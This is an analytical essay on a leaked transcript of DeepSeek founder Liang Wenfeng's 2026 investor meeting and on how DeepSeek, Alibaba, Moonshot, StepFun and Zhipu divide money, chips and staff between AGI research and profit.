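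The pause in the funding round is good evidence that DeepSeek's founder said something close to what the transcript contains. A forgery could have made him just as angry, but he could have denied it at once, which would have been much less disruptive than delaying the round. DeepSeek didn't immediately reply when Bloomberg asked about the transcript, and Bloomberg's sources treated the comments as his.

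Nobody has verified the text line by line, and someone could have altered a genuine transcript before passing it on. The Gelonghui version replaces a company's name with asterisks and leaves several sentences unfinished. Other sources support the transcript's account of Liang's general views but not most of its figures for chips, revenue and staff, so those figures deserve less confidence.

### No ceiling in sight

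Liang told the investors that DeepSeek believes in scaling. He said that larger models work better and gain new functions, and that only a shortage of computing power keeps DeepSeek from building them. According to Liang, DeepSeek chose the size of its models based on what it had the resources to train, not because it thought that size was enough. He said that people in Silicon Valley who say scaling has reached its end are talking about Silicon Valley, and that Chinese firms were still a long way from finding out whether it has.

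He put the largest American models at about 800 billion active parameters and the largest Chinese ones at tens of billions. American laboratories don't publish these numbers, so his figure must be an estimate. He said that training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting research. DeepSeek couldn't afford it even if it spent the whole funding round. He hoped to begin training a model with about 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026.

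The size term of the scaling law, A/N^a, gives a rough idea of what such steps are worth. Liang described DeepSeek's present scale as about 50 billion active parameters, and the corrected Chinchilla constants give these values if N counts only active parameters:

| Active parameters | Size term | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 0.092 | |
| 150 billion | 0.063 | 0.029 |
| 800 billion | 0.035 | 0.028 |

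Tripling the model's size brings about the same gain as then making it more than five times larger again. The loss never stops falling, so Liang can be right that there is no ceiling even though returns shrink quickly.

Liang's own experience is weak evidence that scaling has no ceiling, because DeepSeek couldn't have run into one above 150 billion active parameters. He said American models showed no ceiling either, but he can judge those only from outside.

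One investor then pressed him further, taking the earlier discussion to mean that further scaling of language models was "enough". Liang replied that he could say only that he saw no upper limit for now. The Low Down leaves out the question and attaches this reply to his previous answer. Readers of the English version would therefore miss the most useful part of the exchange, which is that Liang did not endorse the claim that scaling is enough when an investor put it to him.

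### Why scale won't finish the job

Liang described progress as a staircase. Language models were the first step. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, was the step of 2025, and agents were the step of 2026. In his account, each step uses the ones below it, so no work is wasted, but each also reaches a limit. He said chain of thought had taken models past the best people in olympiad mathematics and programming, then stopped short of AGI. He expected agents to solve every problem within their reach and then stop short of it too.

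The next step is continual learning, which Liang explained by comparing a model with a new employee. After two months at a company, the employee knows its people and habits, so when the boss says "ask Xiao Wang to come over", the employee knows who that is. A model has to be told who Xiao Wang is, what his job is, where he sits and how to approach him. Liang thought models already outperform people when given full context and complete instructions. But nobody in an office can supply all that, so the model can't replace the employee.

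In 2024, Yang Zhilin proposed solving the problem of missing context by making the context long enough to hold everything. Liang considered it unrealistic to give a model all the context it would need, but he didn't discuss Yang's proposal. A company's files and messages might also supply more of the missing context than Liang's example implies.

He told another investor that nobody had found a method of continual learning that really worked, and that DeepSeek had ideas that looked promising but hadn't got any of them to work. He called continual learning a problem rather than a technology, and expected the solution to consist of many things. Until someone solved it, he said, DeepSeek could make its models cheaper, faster and better, but he wouldn't call any of them a new generation.

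An investor also asked how to divide researchers between this open problem and the more certain work of improving coding agents. Liang said the open problem needs hardly any resources. People at DeepSeek call such research a lucky dip, which anyone can reach into. It takes very few chips but requires many people thinking about the question.

Liang is optimistic about scaling but doesn't claim that it is enough. He expects large gains from bigger models and would build them immediately if he had the chips. But he also thinks that every method so far has a limit, that the next one doesn't exist yet, and that ideas are scarcer than computing power in the search for it. Someone who thought scale was enough would have no reason to say that ideas are scarcer, least of all to investors whose money was going to buy chips.

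He did come close to claiming that continual learning is the only thing missing for AGI. He said that once a model can learn continually, it will be able to do everything people can do. This fits badly with his remark that AGI consists of many things, and with the history he had just told, in which each new step turned out to have another above it.

### Models that help to build models

Liang expected that, after continual learning, models would research and develop their own successors. He called this the singularity out of habit, then said it wasn't really one, because the change would be continuous and might take a long time. An investor asked whether the process had no critical point. Liang agreed that it had none, but said it would be non-linear, since AI can speed up research on AI.

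Suppose the first generation of models takes ten months to develop and each generation shortens the work on the next by a tenth. The second then takes nine months, the third about eight and the tenth less than four. The pace more than doubles without a sudden jump at any generation. The speed-up can't continue like this forever, because a training run takes time on the chips however quickly a model writes the code.

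Liang said DeepSeek had already begun to work this way. A new model was meant to be useful first to DeepSeek itself and then to customers. Models weren't doing research on their own yet, but he said they were already very useful alongside people. He hoped that AGI without a body could help him produce the next version of the model. This goal is easier to check than the human-level ability in most definitions of AGI, but it is also much narrower.

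Continual learning may not have to come first, since by Liang's own account today's models are already helping to build their successors. His order makes more sense as a forecast about speed, because an assistant that remembered last month's failed experiments would be much more useful to researchers.

Embodied intelligence, meaning robots that act in the physical world, comes last. Liang thought it unavoidable, because people's daily needs are mostly food, clothing, housing and care, which a computer can't provide. But he wanted self-improving models to do the hard work of developing it. He said that doing it by hand now would be slow and miserable, and that DeepSeek would have to work overtime.

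This part of the record probably contains a transcription error. In both the Chinese text and The Low Down's translation, an investor asks why continual learning should come before "general intelligence", and Liang replies that general intelligence will be easy afterwards. But he also says that building it by hand is tiring and needs a lot of data and labour, which is nearly what he had said earlier about embodied intelligence, so he probably meant embodied intelligence here too. If so, the English version makes him sound surer than he was that AGI will follow easily from a single breakthrough.

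When the host read out a question about how long AGI would take, Liang gave no date. He said that under the present approach Chinese firms might match foreign ones within one or two years, perhaps even in 2026, but that the resulting models still wouldn't be AGI because they couldn't learn continually.

### Half the core researchers

In the record, Liang said that half the company was labelling data, which means writing tasks and example answers or judging a model's output. The labellers included "half of our core researchers, our most important people", in The Low Down's translation. He said that progress at this stage comes down to labelling data.

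He gave cost as the reason. High-quality labelling is as expensive in China as in America, and DeepSeek couldn't pay for it on the American scale, so it did the cheaper kinds first. He thought more money wouldn't help much, because Chinese firms had started only about half a year earlier and mainly needed time. He expected them to handle the problem fairly well within a year.

"Half" sounds like a guess, and he may have meant that half the researchers did some labelling, not that they did it full-time. Even so, the remark shows that DeepSeek was still far from the self-improving models on its staircase. A computer can check answers in mathematics and code, but for much of the work that agents do, a skilled person still has to say what a good result looks like.

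The labelling also qualifies Liang's account of how much freedom DeepSeek's researchers have. He told the investors that assigned work should take up no more than half of anyone's time, and that researchers could spend the rest on whatever interested them. Both statements can be true if the labelling fits within the assigned half, but it would then take up most of the time that the core researchers have for joint projects, including the models DeepSeek releases.

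### What the business is for

Liang described DeepSeek's chatbot and its sales of model access as by-products of its work on AGI. The company had no sales staff and hadn't set up customer service. He said it had once considered giving up its chatbot users, but they wouldn't leave.

His rule for pricing was that a batch of chips should earn back its cost in ten months. If the chips last five years, or 60 months, they bring in

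60 ÷ 10 = 6

times what they cost, which is the "six times" Liang mentioned. It leaves out electricity, staff and research. He acknowledged that this price didn't maximize profit. Customers would use about as many tokens if he doubled it, so his revenue would nearly double.

Liang also had a business reason for giving up so much money, though doing so seems like a sacrifice an ordinary software firm wouldn't make. DeepSeek gives its models away, so any cloud company can run them and sell access. He said other companies couldn't match his costs and would make no money at his current price. If he charged much more, they could undercut him. He therefore gives up revenue in the short term but may lose little over several years.

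He expected a few hundred million US dollars in revenue from business customers in 2026, provided demand kept growing and he could buy more chips. About US$1 billion a year would cover all the company's costs, including research. Later in the meeting he said that if demand grew further in 2027, DeepSeek would be close to making a net profit or might already be making one. He can't have been counting the cost of the chips he hoped to buy with the new money.

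If progress stopped, DeepSeek would put all its effort into selling access to its existing models. Liang thought that this alone could support a listed company. When an investor compared DeepSeek with Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, Liang disagreed because DeepSeek had to support itself. "The government won't give me a single cent," he said in The Low Down's translation. He could imagine a company with aims beyond profit, but it would still have to survive. DeepSeek was still a long way from focusing entirely on commerce.

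Liang also argued that no company would keep most of the profit from AI, because a firm that wanted 5% of the world's output would lose to one content with 1%, which would lose to one content with 0.1%. This assumes that the competing models are about equally good, and he did expect the lasting differences between firms to be in cost, timing and user experience.

### Compared with 2023 and 2024

Liang's two interviews with Waves date from before DeepSeek had any outside shareholders.

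| | Subject | Interviews of 2023 and 2024 | Meeting of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | Purpose | AGI first, applications mostly for others | AGI first, products as by-products |
| Stayed | Openness | Publish most results | Keep releasing models, probably including the best |
| Stayed | Scaling | Roughly on course | No ceiling in sight |
| Changed | Route | Three bets, no agreed roadmap | One staircase, with continual learning next |
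| Changed | Date of AGI | Two, five or ten years | None |
| Changed | Outside money | No plans in the short term | Needed, mainly for chips |
| New | First user of each model | | DeepSeek itself |
| New | Core researchers | | About half labelling data |
| New | Fallback | | Selling access to existing models |

DeepSeek kept AGI as its goal after investors came in, and its theory of how to get there became more definite. Liang had made three bets in 2024. By 2026, mathematics and code had become one step in a sequence leading to AGI, and multimodality had been reduced to a component. The 2026 text doesn't mention the conjecture that human thought is a process in language. Liang now said the difference between people and models was in learning.

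The funding round was a less abrupt change for Liang Wenfeng than Guiji Guancha Pro suggested when it wrote, in Sinocism's translation, that the round broke his principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". In the 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he ruled out fundraising, but only in the short term. By 2023 he had already approached venture capitalists and found them unsuited to his plan.

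His view of Chinese efficiency changed more. In 2024 he thought that the best Chinese models needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. In 2026 he described DeepSeek as one to two years behind America while using a twentieth of the computing power. The two estimates are compatible, because methods improve and a follower can copy them. But the newer one is rough, since in the same answer he also put the gap at 12 to 18 months and at 6 to 12 months.

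Liang said that DeepSeek had worked without a formal structure and that he was now dividing it into departments, some with a proper hierarchy, because many things couldn't move forward otherwise. In 2024 researchers could use as many chips as they liked without approval, whereas now they could explore as far as the company's computing power allowed.

### Conviction or a pitch

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* portrays the speaker as a sincere man with an unusual and very personal view of the world. It describes his conviction as hard to doubt because he has put so much of his own wealth into the company. It says a single idea runs through the meeting, that machines which can learn will lead to general intelligence and that nothing else is worth solving now. The article slightly overstates his position when it says he considers world models irrelevant to higher intelligence, because in the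 Chinese text he limits that judgement to the present stage.

A sceptic would reply that Liang was speaking to investors who wanted to hear about AGI. One said he was moved by Liang's opening remarks and compared DeepSeek to a banyan tree full of birds. Liang was modest, but he also made very large promises. The smallest share of the world's output he named, a tenth of a per cent, is more than US$100 billion a year. He expected the AI era to produce many companies worth a trillion (he didn't name the currency) and thought DeepSeek would be one. He said his team was certain to achieve AGI as long as it stayed together.

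The sceptic is right that those passages are what a founder would say to raise money, and they add nothing to the evidence that he believes in AGI. The same is true of his statement that scaling has no visible ceiling, because it is also the best argument for giving DeepSeek billions to spend on chips.

Other passages are harder to explain as salesmanship, because they are more candid than a pitch needs to be to win trust. Liang told investors who were paying for chips that the decisive research needs hardly any, and that nobody knew how to do it. He said that large-model companies would never keep unusually high profits and that he was deliberately charging less than he could. He also said that DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant" chips, in ChinaTalk's translation, which points to a legal risk that a careful fundraiser would not have mentioned.

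Liang may not have needed to pitch to the investors. The Low Down says that the round was fully subscribed and that it closed in May, although Fan and Li say it closed in June. At the meeting, Liang spoke as if the money were already on its way, and said he had chosen the investors carefully. But talks on the second round began within weeks, and if he expected to raise money again, he had reason to keep his backers enthusiastic.

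Liang's consistency with his earlier interviews is stronger evidence of his views than his tone. A founder who had used AGI only to win over investors would probably have changed his story once he found some. Liang told investors what he had told Waves when his own hedge fund was financing DeepSeek, and he added the doubts about method that a researcher would add. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that he wants AGI. It is also fair evidence that he believes scaling is useful but insufficient, since calling it insufficient did not help him raise money for chips.

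Chinese officials are a less likely audience for Liang's remarks. ChinaTalk thinks that he has partly settled into the role of national champion, and he did speak of a historic opportunity for Chinese chips. But he also told the investors that almost all of the machines DeepSeek was about to buy were from Nvidia, which he would hardly have stressed in a speech meant for officials.

ChinaTalk also notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting, and they don't appear in the Chinese text either. The greatest risk Liang mentioned was that his staff might leave, and he treated false statements by models as a low-priority product problem. He described models that would develop their own successors but didn't say how anyone would check those successors. He also expected DeepSeek's strongest models to stay open, so other people could download and modify them and DeepSeek couldn't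 take them back.

The investors asked about chips, timing, products and the stock market, but not about any of this, so the silence reflects their interests as well as his. It doesn't prove that he has no view on the dangers. But he could easily have raised the subject himself, since he opened the meeting by saying that DeepSeek acted out of great goodwill towards the world, and then spoke at length about where the technology was going.

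## Where the money, computing power and staff went

Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek wanted AGI. He gave up nothing by saying so, but soon afterwards he had to settle the terms on which they could invest and decide what to do with their money. All five firms have made similar choices, and a company that wanted only profit might have made some of them differently.

The size of a bill is a poor guide to what it reveals. What counts is how likely each kind of firm was to pay it:

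odds after = odds before × P(action, if the firm wants AGI) ÷ P(action, if it wants only profit)

A cheap decision can be better evidence than an expensive one that a firm wants AGI. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a firm is equally likely to want AGI or only profit. If a firm that wants AGI has a 95% chance of buying more chips and one that wants only profit has a 90% chance, a purchase raises the probability that the buyer wants AGI from 50% to just 51%, however many billions it spends. If the chances of turning away paying customers so that researchers can have the chips are 30% and 5% respectively, doing so raises the probability from 50% to 86%.

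### DeepSeek's June round

DeepSeek raised just over 50 billion yuan (US$7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round. Jiang reported in June that Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan, or 40%. The largest outside investors were Tencent, with 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL, with 5 billion, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek to raise fresh capital at US$74 billion valuation*.

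Most of the outside investors hold their stakes through a limited partnership that Liang manages, rather than owning DeepSeek shares directly, and they have to keep those stakes for five years. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal story, attributes both terms to people familiar with the deal. The Information reported that these investors have no votes. Reuters relayed that claim but couldn't verify it, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. The claim is plausible because the manager of a limited partnership normally makes its decisions.

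China's national AI fund got better terms. It invested directly and reportedly kept its voting rights and the freedom to sell its stake. An earlier plan had the fund leading the round, but it put in only about US$150 million, for roughly 0.25% of the company.

Reports give several dates for the round, mostly because they describe different stages. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* dates it to April, with a closing in late June. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that talks in April were still about at least US$300 million at a valuation of US$10 billion. Liang addressed the investors in May. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* reports that the investors in one fund had paid by 17 June, and Jiang reported the round closed a day later. Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker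 with 40 million yuan in that fund, learned only on 15 July that the investment was complete.

The valuations are harder to reconcile. The first two figures below come from dividing what a fund paid by the stake it got.

| Basis | Value in billions of yuan |
|---|---|
| Korrun's fund, 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% | 351 |
| Jiuan Medical, 750 million yuan for about 0.21% | 357 |
| Jiang's source, after the investment | 400 |
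| The Business Times' sources, after the investment | 450 |

A company worth 350 billion yuan before it receives 50 billion is worth 400 billion afterwards, so the three lower figures could describe the same price. This is possible only if Korrun and Jiuan calculated their stakes before counting all the new shares. AsiaOne cautions that the filings don't specify whether the funds bought new or existing shares, or what rights came with them. The figure of 450 billion, which Reuters reported in July, fits less well. Reuters had given a range of 350 to 400 billion in June, and that range seems more likely to be right.

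### Who could make DeepSeek change course

The June investors can't outvote Liang, and most of them can't sell their shares until the middle of 2031. Liang would have kept control even without the partnership, because he held nearly 90% of the company before the round and 81.65% in June, according to registry filings cited by The Straits Times. The partnership matters more for later years, because it prevents early backers from joining newer shareholders to vote against him.

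These terms probably cost Liang little. Investors normally pay less for shares they can't vote or sell, but in two months the amount under discussion had grown from US$300 million to US$7.4 billion, so he could choose his backers. His own 20 billion yuan was a bigger commitment, but it bought him shares that the next round valued at between 22 and 29 billion yuan, depending on which June valuation is correct.

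The terms protect the goal of AGI only as long as Liang shares it, and a founder who planned to make a fortune from selling model access would want the same control. But the terms do make it hard for anyone else to turn DeepSeek into an ordinary software company, so a founder who feared pressure to become one would ask for them.

DeepSeek started its next funding round in July at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan. Liang's anger over the leaked transcript temporarily delayed it. In October the round's total doubled from 50 billion to 100 billion yuan within half a month, with existing shareholders supplying about half, and the round was complete by late November. The Straits Times puts the company's implied value at US$86 billion, which is close to the 600 billion yuan (about US$90 billion) obtained by adding the new money to the pre-money valuation.

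Liang doesn't seem to have bought many shares this time. If he had bought none, his stake would have fallen to

81.65% × 500 ÷ 600 = 68.0%

The registry put his stake at 67.4%. If he had again supplied 40% of the money, he would have owned about 75%. Other people therefore paid for nearly all of this round.

His remaining stake is just above two-thirds, the share of votes that Chinese company law requires to change a company's articles or capital. If DeepSeek issued new shares equal to 2% of the enlarged company when it listed, his stake would fall below that threshold. But he may control more votes through the partnership, and Shanghai's STAR Market, where DeepSeek plans to list, lets founders hold shares with extra votes. The later investment therefore weakens his protection but is far from removing it.

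Investors have more influence through money they haven't yet invested than through money they have already put in. Some of the June backers had already pushed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users, Mint reports, and by the autumn Liang was asking existing shareholders for about another 50 billion yuan. After a listing, shareholders can sell on any trading day. A falling share price would make raising more money more expensive and staff shares less attractive, even if nobody could outvote Liang.

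The state has also become more involved. City News Service's *DeepSeek Nears Massive 100 Billion Yuan Funding Round* (2026) lists state-backed funds among the autumn investors but gives no amounts. Beijing's influence depends little on those shares, because DeepSeek needs regulators' approval to go public.

#### What 150 billion yuan is for

The two rounds raised about 150 billion yuan, or US$22 billion. In the leaked record, Liang said about US$1 billion a year would cover all of DeepSeek's costs. At that rate the money would last more than 20 years, so he must have meant to spend it much faster. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*, the autumn round is meant to fund model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment, and the company is building a large data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia.

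Someone who sees no ceiling to scaling would do this, but so would a company whose customers wanted more tokens than it could supply. The Business Times reports that DeepSeek plans to design its own inference chip, and this plan fits the commercial explanation slightly better. Inference means running a finished model, and making it cheaper mainly helps to serve customers, although reinforcement learning also needs a lot of it.

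DeepSeek also planned to double its staff across departments, including those for data centres and agents. Agents could bring in revenue, and Liang had named them as the 2026 step towards AGI, so the plan to hire for them doesn't show whether revenue or AGI motivated him.

He had told investors that DeepSeek would leave robots until its models could do most of the work. Yet The Standard reports that the company agreed to lead a seed round for Winverse AI, a robotics start-up, and had bought 2% of the robot maker Unitree. The Winverse round was worth tens of millions of US dollars, less than 1% of what DeepSeek had raised. Making small investments to follow other companies' robotics work is consistent with DeepSeek putting off its own.

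### Alibaba's data centres

Alibaba is spending far more than any of the start-ups. Spread evenly, Wu's three-year plan for AI infrastructure, 380 billion yuan according to TechNode, comes to

380 ÷ 12 ≈ 31.7 billion yuan a quarter

Alibaba's capital expenditure reached 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2026, up 60% from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. This implies about 31.5 billion yuan in the same quarter a year earlier, almost exactly the quarterly average under Alibaba's spending plan. Some of the 50.5 billion will have gone on things other than AI, but Alibaba was spending faster than an even split of the plan would require.

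The 2032 target is harder to compare with spending because Wu expressed it as a tenfold rise in energy use from 2022. If Alibaba kept its capital expenditure at the September level until the end of 2032, it would spend another 1.26 trillion yuan, more than three times the original plan.

#### How much ordinary demand would justify

Alibaba's cloud customers may explain most of this. The company's recurring revenue from customers outside the group rose 67% to about 37 billion yuan in the quarter, according to Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026). That is about 14.8 billion yuan more than a year earlier.

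Against this stands the cost of the new equipment. Suppose Alibaba's capital expenditure over the year averaged 41 billion yuan a quarter, halfway between the two known figures, for a total of 164 billion. If everything it bought lasts five years, or 20 quarters, the cost is

164 ÷ 20 = 8.2 billion yuan a quarter

The extra revenue would cover that and leave 6.6 billion for electricity, staff and financing. But if the chips are out of date after three years, the cost rises to 13.7 billion and only 1.1 billion is left. Alibaba would then need demand to keep growing quickly. The calculation slightly understates the return on Alibaba's spending, because equipment bought in September had hardly begun to bring in revenue.

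The cloud division's adjusted operating margin, which is calculated after equipment depreciation, rose from 10% to 14.5%. These results could also justify building more data centres, even if the board had no interest in superintelligence.

Demand for computing power that looks ordinary may still depend on somebody's belief in AGI. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings* reports that Alibaba said demand was broadening beyond AI laboratories to carmakers, banks and biotechnology firms. Laboratories were evidently important customers before that, and some of them rent computing power because they hope to build AGI. If they lost faith in that goal or ran out of investors, Alibaba would lose part of the demand that justifies its spending.

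The division that contains Alibaba's AI laboratories and apps is a better place to look for belief in superintelligence. It lost 10.5 billion yuan in the quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, compared with a loss of 3.4 billion a year earlier. Alibaba did not have to accept that loss to serve its cloud customers. However, the company attributes the larger loss partly to investment in AI and partly to the cost of running the Qwen app, and an internet company might subsidize a popular app for years without believing in superintelligence.

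#### When investors stopped cheering

Alibaba's share price now provides a better test of its commitment to AI spending than it did at the time of Wu's 2025 keynote. The shares nearly doubled during 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*, so promising to spend on AI was also a way to please shareholders. By November 2026, the shares had fallen about 40% that year, partly because investors were worried about the spending. Alibaba had still raised its capital expenditure and, in August, launched a US$10 billion share sale to pay for data centres. Its cash outflows exceeded its inflows by 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter.

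Alibaba kept spending when a company that had talked about superintelligence only for the sake of its share price would have had good reason to slow down. That makes the share price a less likely explanation for the spending, but it doesn't show whether Wu was relying on superintelligence or on customer orders. When he defended "aggressive" investment in November 2025, he cited market demand. A year later the finance chief, Toby Xu, said that Alibaba would judge its AI investment by the return on capital and aim for positive free cash flow. That rule is sensible for a cloud company, but it would be strange for one that thought the race to superintelligence mattered more than the next few years' profits.

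### Moonshot's turn from users to models

Moonshot gave up a possible consumer business before it had much else. The shift began in late 2024, when Yang returned to models. Moonshot had advertised its Kimi chatbot heavily but reportedly cut that spending sharply in early 2025.

Moonshot's cut to its advertising is consistent with a belief that only better models lead to AGI, but a firm interested only in profit would have made the same cut. DeepSeek had just won a huge audience with hardly any advertising, so buying users had begun to look like a waste of money. StepFun came to the same conclusion about its own apps. Moonshot's use of its resources is slightly more informative, since it could have kept the savings or built cheaper applications on another company's model.

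Investors then paid for the models. *Moonshot AI*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra, reports that the company raised US$2 billion in May 2026 and US$3.5 billion in July, and closed another round in October. The table compares each valuation with the latest annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. The April and June revenue figures also appear in The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). The August figure is Sacra's estimate.

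| Round in 2026 | Valuation | Latest annualized revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | US$20 billion | US$200 million (April) | 100 |
| July | US$35 billion | US$300 million (June) | 117 |
| October | US$50 billion | US$1 billion (August) | 50 |

Moonshot's revenue more than tripled in the two months around the release of Kimi K3. In October, investors valued the company more highly than before but paid half as much per dollar of sales, so its valuation depended less on expected growth. This helps a founder who wants to build AGI, because revenue from customers now covers some of the company's costs. Moonshot could lose some of that revenue if it puts research ahead of customers.

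Little of the new money can have gone on K3's main training run. If the model read 30 trillion tokens, with 104.2 billion active parameters, pre-training took

6 × (104.2 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 operations

On the same assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chips as before, Moonshot's pre-training run would have taken 13 million chip-hours and cost about US$26 million. This estimate relies on a guess at the number of tokens and excludes failed runs, experiments, reinforcement learning and salaries. Even at ten times that cost, the run would have used less than 5% of what Moonshot raised in May and July. The size of its funding rounds is therefore weak evidence about its faith in pre-training.

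K3's popularity soon strained Moonshot's computing capacity, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot, like Zhipu, therefore has to divide its chips between pursuing AGI and making a profit. How it divides them would be better evidence of its priorities than how much money it has raised.

Moonshot's other decisions since July have been commercial. Anyone can download K3's parameters, but a company that sells access to models and has more than US$20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement to use K3 commercially. Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's revenue from K3. In June DoNews wrote that Moonshot had more than 10 billion yuan in cash and was in no rush to list, but in July, days after K3 came out, Moonshot told investors that it might list within six months. TechNode's *Moonshot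 AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) reports that it applied confidentially to the Hong Kong exchange around the start of September. It hoped to raise US$3 billion.

A company with that much cash didn't need a listing to survive. But a company that believes in scaling always needs more capital, and the best time to raise it is in the months after a successful model. The early investors also want a way to sell their shares. Any one of these reasons would be enough, so it's impossible to tell from the listing which of them persuaded Yang.

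### StepFun's phones

StepFun has moved furthest from laboratory work. It began with its own apps and models for other companies' devices. The apps failed. Huxiu's *阶跃星辰：一家AI公司找答案的三年* (2026), a history of the company, reports that StepFun closed its role-playing app Maopaoya, and that its general assistant had about 506,000 monthly users and ranked 33rd. The device business grew to more than 42 million installations through phone makers such as OPPO, Honor and ZTE. StepFun also developed a voice system with Geely for the Galaxy M9 car.

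On 26 January 2026 StepFun announced a funding round of over 5 billion yuan and made Yin Qi its chairman. 陳's *中國版「xAI+特斯拉」來了？* reports that it declared two long-term strategies at the same time, foundation models and AI in devices. Jiang Daxin remained chief executive, in charge of research and daily operations, while Yin took over strategy, fundraising and the device business. Huxiu describes the change as a move from a technical roadmap to a business that can cover its own costs. Yin had helped to plan StepFun's strategy since 2023, and much of its core algorithm team came from his earlier company, Megvii.

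StepFun then raised nearly US$2.5 billion more. The new investors included ZTE, the phone manufacturer Huaqin and the image-sensor maker OmniVision, according to The Standard's *Stepfun, China's AI Six Tigers, finishes new US$2.5b funding round*. Such companies' interest in phones is much more obvious than their interest in AGI.

StepFun showed its own phone, the STEPX Neo, in Shanghai in July and claimed it was the world's first AI phone (Chang, *China’s StepFun beats Apple and OpenAI to ‘world’s first AI phone’*, 2026). It launched the phone on 13 October, at prices from 3,999 yuan. The phone's assistant, Amoo, is part of the operating system and can carry out tasks across several apps, according to Gizchina's *STEPX Neo Is an AI Phone That Wants to Replace App Controls* (2026).

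The phone could bring in far more revenue per device than StepFun earns now. DoNews puts the company's 2025 revenue at about 500 million yuan, or at most about 12 yuan for each of the 42 million devices. StepFun could match that revenue by selling 125,000 phones at 3,999 yuan. But most of the money would go on components, manufacturing and repairs, and a company with no experience of selling phones could easily lose money on each one.

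Jiang could also defend the phone on technical grounds. He thinks agents need to perceive what is happening around their users. StepFun can decide what the model may see and do on a StepFun phone, whereas it has to negotiate this with the manufacturer on an OPPO or Honor phone. But StepFun didn't need to make phones to study perception, and it already had more users through 42 million devices than a new brand is likely to reach for years.

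#### Whether StepFun still trains large general models

In February, 董 (2026) reported in *印奇挂帅后，阶跃星辰要做大模型第三股？* that StepFun would keep investing in its general language models and move from Step 3.5 to Step 4. StepFun released Step 3.7 Flash, a model for agents, around the start of June. In late November, Huxiu still counted training the next model among the costs the company had to cover alongside the phone.

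StepFun still trains its own models, which is the best evidence that it hasn't abandoned its goal. Other Chinese start-ups chose easier businesses, with Baichuan turning to medicine and 01.AI to applications for companies. StepFun could have put an open model from DeepSeek or Alibaba on its phones and saved most of the cost of research. It may have had commercial reasons not to, since using another firm's model would mean depending on a competitor, and a developer of general models can ask investors for a higher valuation than a phone brand can. But training is an expensive way to get those benefits for a firm with 500 million yuan in revenue.

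Jiang said in 2026 that StepFun had more than 500 employees, nearly 80% of them in algorithms or other technical jobs. Technical jobs can include adapting a voice assistant to a car, so the figure doesn't show how many employees do research.

Some people who joined StepFun for the research have left. Huxiu links the departures to repeated changes of product, which led to merged teams and new managers. At least 30 former employees were told that StepFun would buy back their share options. The company raised its offer from 49 yuan (about US$7) to US$10 an option, but they didn't reach an agreement, and the case was still in court in November. Departures like these would follow if StepFun had used AGI mainly to attract researchers and then put them to work on products, but also if it had made an honest attempt at research and its apps had failed. The 30 former employees are also few compared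 with the 500 people who work there.

### Where AGI and profit pull apart

All five firms have spent heavily on models, and each can give a business reason for it. Liang can give one even for his low prices.

The profit and AGI motives can be told apart when a choice helps one and harms the other. A shortage of chips forces such a choice every day, between serving paying customers and running experiments that may lead nowhere. A fall in the market forces a harder one. The Straits Times was already reporting on cracks in the AI boom in November 2026, after American shares fell. If money becomes scarce, a firm that wants only profit should cut its long-term research first and keep whatever customers pay for, while a firm that wants AGI should give up products, staff perks or independence before that research. Until the end of 2026, none of the five firms had to choose under that kind of pressure,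 because investors were still willing to fund both.

| Firm and stated goal | Costliest action consistent with the goal | Strongest action against it | Commercial explanation of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: AGI | Liang invested about 20 billion yuan of his own and kept outside investors from steering the company | It took 150 billion yuan in two rounds and prepared to list, which gives investors more influence | Control and shares both gain value if DeepSeek succeeds, and customers need the chips too |
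| Moonshot AI: AGI, with no finish line | It moved resources from its consumer app to large models while revenue was small | It hurried to list after K3 and sought a share of cloud companies' K3 revenue | Better models won more paying customers than advertising did, and K3's success was a good moment to raise money |
| Zhipu AI: machines that think like humans | It spent almost 6 billion yuan on research from 2022 to 2025, against revenue of 1.2 billion | It held research spending flat in late 2025 while revenue almost tripled | Capable models sell subscriptions, and smaller losses help a company that is about to list |
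| StepFun: AGI through multimodal models | It went on training general models after two of its rivals had turned to narrower businesses | It put money and staff into making and selling its own phone | Its own model frees it from suppliers, and a phone could earn far more per user than a licence |
| Alibaba: superintelligence | It raised capital spending by 60% and accepted larger losses on its AI laboratories and apps while its shares fell | It tied further AI investment to return on capital and positive free cash flow | Cloud demand is growing fast enough to justify much of the spending, and shareholders want to see a return |
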